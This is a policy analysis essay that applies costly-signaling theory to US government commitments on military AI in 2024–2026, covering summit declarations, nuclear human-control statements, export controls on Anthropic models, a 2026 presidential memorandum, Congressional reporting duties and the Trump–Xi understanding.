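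A company's agreement with government policy is informative only if the company was free to disagree. Trump's June 2026 memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Suppliers now have a commercial reason to endorse official policy, so their support is weaker evidence that the policy is sound or that the government is sincere about it.

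### Signals that contradict each other

CSET calls the practice of sending several signals at once "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can reinforce or undercut one another. US government signals clearly undercut one another in June 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The controls covered every foreign location and every foreign national inside the United States. An official said the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and after the department failed to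 persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

Less than two weeks later, the US government was asking other countries to join its AI partnership. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the embargo undermined the administration's own drive to export American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the export program no longer mattered to decision makers. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* concluded that the US government had shown it could cut off access to American models at any time, without publishing its criteria or giving notice.

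The theory of costly signals helps explain why partners might have taken the embargo more seriously than the summit. A government gives up little by signing a joint statement, whereas the embargo hurt an American company and one of the administration's own priorities. Participants in a July discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues said that many signatories were soon seeking reassurance about their access to American models. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* on a draft US letter warning signatories that they could not also join China's rival framework. Complying would have made them more dependent on a supplier that had just shown it might cut them off.

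CSET's warning suggests that before announcing a policy, officials could list the government's other recent messages to the same audience and consider how the new one looks alongside them. This check would have shown diplomats that they needed to explain the embargo before the summit, though it would not have settled whether security concerns justified it.

### Secrecy and rehearsal

Transparency makes promises easier to check, but CSET notes that it conflicts with privacy and security. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in 2026 after Anthropic's talks failed, and said it shared Anthropic's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* objects that the deployment is classified, so the public cannot independently tell whether its safeguards work. But opening it to inspection might reveal military plans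 to an enemy. For civilian systems, Patell and Guest point out that proving the absence of secret AI models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, which could expose much about lawful private activity.

CSET says governments need to manage these trade-offs, but leaves the hardest decision to them. Governments could partly address this by showing sensitive evidence to a small group of cleared inspectors or legislators. This protects secrets better than publication, but reassures only people who trust the group.

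The most specific recommendation is to include costly signals in tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis, and in dialogues with allies and competitors. Governments can then learn how others read a signal before a mistake does any damage. According to research described in Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, national security experts may be less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as an accidental shootdown of an aircraft, than after an error by an AI-directed system. An exercise could tell one group that a person shot down an aircraft and another that a machine did, then test whether an apology, an offer of compensation or a suspension of the system calms each group.

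Such a scenario is fairly easy to play with allies but harder with rivals, who have reasons to hide how they would really respond. Still, the US and Chinese governments do talk about AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the leaders' May 2026 summit with making discussion of it more pragmatic.

### How large a cost is enough?

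The recommendations set no threshold for how much an official should stake on a promise. In theory, the expected penalty for breaking it must exceed the gain, but officials rarely know that gain, and a rival may estimate it very differently.

Patell and Guest show how hard the condition can be to meet by considering a future in which AI gives the United States overwhelming power over its rivals. The gains from exploiting that power might be so large that an aggressive government would accept any ordinary sacrifice to appear restrained until it was ready. One of their more speculative remedies is for the United States to keep a significant number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. But if the stake were small enough for American politicians to accept, it might be too small to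 deter a government that expected AI to make it vastly richer.

The size of a budget can also mislead. Patell and Guest note that spending on making AI systems follow instructions may reveal little, because governments and developers want obedient systems anyway. The same reasoning applies to the testing facilities that CSET lists as a sunk cost. A rival should count only what the Pentagon spends beyond what it would have spent on testing for its own benefit, and the rival usually can't measure that excess. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, calls for research and pilot projects on credible signaling, and predicts that without them militaries and companies will cut more corners on safety for fear that others will outcompete them.

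## What governments signaled about military AI from 2024 to 2026

Events since 2023 give some idea of how governments treat their promises about military AI. CSET's report predates these events, so the table applies Quek's four mechanisms to cases the report does not discuss.

| Signal | Content | Form | Likely cost of breaking it | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 states, including the United States, support responsible military AI | Non-binding summit text | Embarrassment, if anyone finds out | Weakly tied hands |
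| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement | Damage to reputation and to US-China relations | Weakly tied hands |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | US statute | A dispute with Congress, but no set penalty | Tied hands |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 states support human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons | Non-binding summit text | As for the Blueprint, but only for the 35 | Weakly tied hands |
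| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | Faster adoption of AI, under accountable commanders | Presidential order | Criticism at home; the president can amend it | Barely tied hands |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | A human takes part in launching major military operations | A US official's spoken account | Very little without an agreed text | Close to cheap talk |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | States will draft rules on autonomous weapons | Decision of a UN conference | Blame for stalling the talks | Small installment costs |

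### Two summits, two American answers

China attended the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the summit's Blueprint for Action. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, which called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This returned the United States to a promise that it had removed, in almost the same words, from its own Political Declaration ten months earlier.

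At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states supported the Pathways to Action. Reuters reported that neither the United States nor China did so. The lower total is hard to interpret because, according to delegates who spoke to Reuters, uncertainty about transatlantic relations had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts.

The American refusal is more informative. A government would have little reason to withhold its signature if signing had no consequences. Officials either thought the text might constrain them a little or wanted to show their dislike of multilateral AI governance. Neither motive is strong evidence of how the Pentagon uses AI, but in either case the refusal shows that an American endorsement in 2024 was a poor guide to American policy 17 months later.

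### A nuclear statement and a nuclear statute

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean had publicly invited China to make such a statement earlier that year. Like the American, British and French pledge, the statement covers only the final decision, not the AI advice behind it.

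No foreign government can inspect the software in another nuclear power's launch procedures, so a breach would probably stay hidden. The statement is still fairly believable, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. Cheap talk works when lying brings no benefit, as with Sally's honest answer in Farrell and Rabin's example. But a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders might see an advantage in automatic retaliation, and its promise would be more valuable and harder to trust.

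Congress addressed the same danger in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Only another act of Congress can repeal the section, whereas a later president could easily disown the Lima statement. But section 1638 is weaker than its legal form suggests, because it declares a policy without banning any particular conduct or setting a penalty.

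Section 1638's durability mattered in June 2026, because it stayed in force when Trump's order on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded Biden's 2024 national security memorandum and its "associated guidance". On a natural reading, that guidance includes the framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions.

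The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's version had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

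### When the sender or the stakes change

Patell and Guest suggest one way signals can lose credibility over time. In their scenario, America has overwhelming AI power, and two problems make promises of restraint hard to believe.

Type shift, the change in a sender's aims described earlier, can happen without an election. A rival may suspect that power will change the people in office, so that a government content with restraint today will be tempted to dominate once it can.

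The power shift problem concerns what the sender could gain. A penalty that looks large now may become trivial if AI makes the sender far richer and stronger, which is an extreme version of Yoder's problem with rising states. Spending money up front does not solve this, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack and will spend just as much to look harmless.

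The earlier example of a state deciding whether to cheat can show both problems. The state gained 3 from being believed and a further 2 from cheating, and lost 4 if others discovered the breach. The version below assumes that others are certain to discover any breach, and its changed gains are invented.

| Situation | Gain from cheating | Penalty | Keep the promise | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
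| Original government | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Type shift: a successor wants the advantage more | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Power shift: the original government, after AI has made the advantage larger | 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Both changes make cheating worthwhile even with perfect detection, so verification alone can't fix either problem. The penalty has to grow with the temptation to cheat.

The change of administration in January 2025 looks like a type shift. Biden's officials may have been sincere when they endorsed the Blueprint, but a rival who relied on their endorsement would still have misjudged American policy in 2026. A power shift is a more distant concern for today's military AI. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give one country dominance. They add that reassurance is easier if rivals share this doubt or expect any American lead to be temporary, because a promise then has to hold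 only until the balance changes again.

### Trump's order to speed up military AI

The memorandum of June 5, 2026 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells national security agencies to make the most advanced AI models widely available to their staff without delay. It also requires systems to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this puts accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

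Outsiders can do little to hold the government to these assurances. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, and it calls for a classified annex. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The administration's other actions point more clearly toward speed. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy containing the line "speed wins" and the judgment that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon is now setting deadlines for it. Creating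 a command takes money and staff and provokes disputes over authority, so it is a costlier signal of interest in autonomous weapons than any recent US declaration has been of restraint. Interest and restraint can coexist, though, since a military could field many such weapons and still supervise them closely.

### Has Washington kept its earlier commitments?

Directive 3000.09 remained in force for more than 16 months after the change of administration. The June memorandum then gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update it. No new text appears to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or has not released the result. Ordering a revision does not break a promise, since Biden's Pentagon had also revised the directive. What the new text says will matter more than the order, especially if it drops the senior reviews or the requirement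 for human judgment.

The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. Frequent updates make sense for a fast-moving technology, but a rival can infer less about future conduct from a rule that may change every year.

The Political Declaration's status is harder to establish. The United States does not appear to have formally reaffirmed it or withdrawn from it since January 2025, and the June memorandum does not mention it. "Ignored" is probably the best description so far, although some of its measures remain in the directive. Silence is also the easiest way to leave such a commitment, because a formal withdrawal would have given the other endorsers an occasion to object.

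There is no sign that any of those endorsers has penalized the United States. The visible pressure has come from Americans and concerned the directive and the memorandum. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, one of his six questions was whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that adversaries could deliberately cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights.

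Gallego's question points to a penalty that could work better than embarrassment. If a malfunctioning American drone kills an ally's soldiers, the ally can close an airbase without proving that anyone broke measure E or measure I of the Declaration. That risk gives the Pentagon a reason to test its weapons properly, but it may do little to discourage weapons that work reliably without human judgment.

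The Senate committee went beyond letters and drafted legislation that would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. Democrats wrote much of the text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang calls its passage uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

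### Congress makes breaches easier to find

Congress has also made the directive harder to ignore quietly. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials still would not say which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Basumallik and colleagues describe three duties that Congress has since imposed on the Pentagon:

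- The fiscal 2024 defense act requires a briefing for the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified, and must explain the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it will last.

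AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that the section also added legal reviews to the annual reports. These duties raise *p*, the chance of detection in the earlier example, at least for American legislators. Foreign governments benefit only if Congress passes the information on. But if the rewritten directive required fewer reviews, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and would have less to report, although it would still have to brief Congress on the change.

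In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on Pentagon AI projects that included target-recognition weapons. Officials said that such projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Foreign rivals could already see the published policy, but it took an auditor with inside access to show that practice fell short of it. This is also relevant to the Declaration, whose first measure asks states to adopt and implement principles for military AI.

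### The Trump–Xi understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report, which AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains no agreed text or Chinese confirmation and does not specify the "other safeguards" it mentions. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

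Bessent's words leave the scope uncertain. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second, narrower version would allow software to pick every target in an air campaign that a general had approved. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard in the Lima statement, because a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved but may not be in control.

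The understanding covers more kinds of force than the Lima statement did, but a breach would be harder to identify. Bessent presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, so the administration would lose a little credibility at home by breaking it. Xi would lose less, unless Beijing confirms the terms. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a common text. They could start from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which sets out an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take.

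### Geneva begins drafting

On November 21, 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after discussing the subject for 13 years. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

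Agreeing to negotiate commits a state mainly to sending diplomats, and a government that wants no rules can join the talks to slow them down. The American position is still informative because the US government openly says it prefers to avoid binding limits. This is consistent with the position of the Biden administration, which also opposed a binding treaty. A rival that ignored both presidents' friendlier declarations and assumed continued US opposition would have predicted correctly.

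The timetable makes type shift a practical problem, because two years of drafting would end around the US presidential election of November 2028. The administration that helps write the text may not be the one that decides whether to accept it. The five-year American plan would have run well into the next presidential term.

### Is a norm taking hold?

These statements can also be read more hopefully. Kahn argues that norms build up gradually through many overlapping initiatives, and human control of nuclear decisions has now appeared in an American, British and French pledge, the Seoul Blueprint, the Lima statement and a US statute. After taking office in January 2025, Trump discarded much of Biden's AI policy, but according to Bessent he agreed with Xi on a related principle for major military operations. This suggests that support for human control does not depend only on who is in office.

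The June memorandum contains a small piece of evidence for this view. In it, the administration accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Officials would gain nothing from this accusation if they thought nobody cared about human oversight, so even an administration in a hurry to adopt AI apparently expects the accusation to hurt its competitors.

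But self-interest could produce the same pattern without any norm. Presidents and generals like to control their own forces, and would say so whether or not other governments expected it. Cases where human judgment puts a military at a disadvantage could distinguish the two explanations. One example is defense against a swarm of drones that arrives faster than a person can approve each shot. If armed forces kept people involved in such cases, or felt obliged to justify each exception, a norm would be the better explanation.

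Little public evidence of that kind exists. The Senate committee's draft would create some by requiring autonomous weapons to record how they select targets and by setting up a repository of failures and near misses. Foreign rivals might never see those records, but Congress could use them to check whether American commanders were exercising the judgment that successive administrations have promised.
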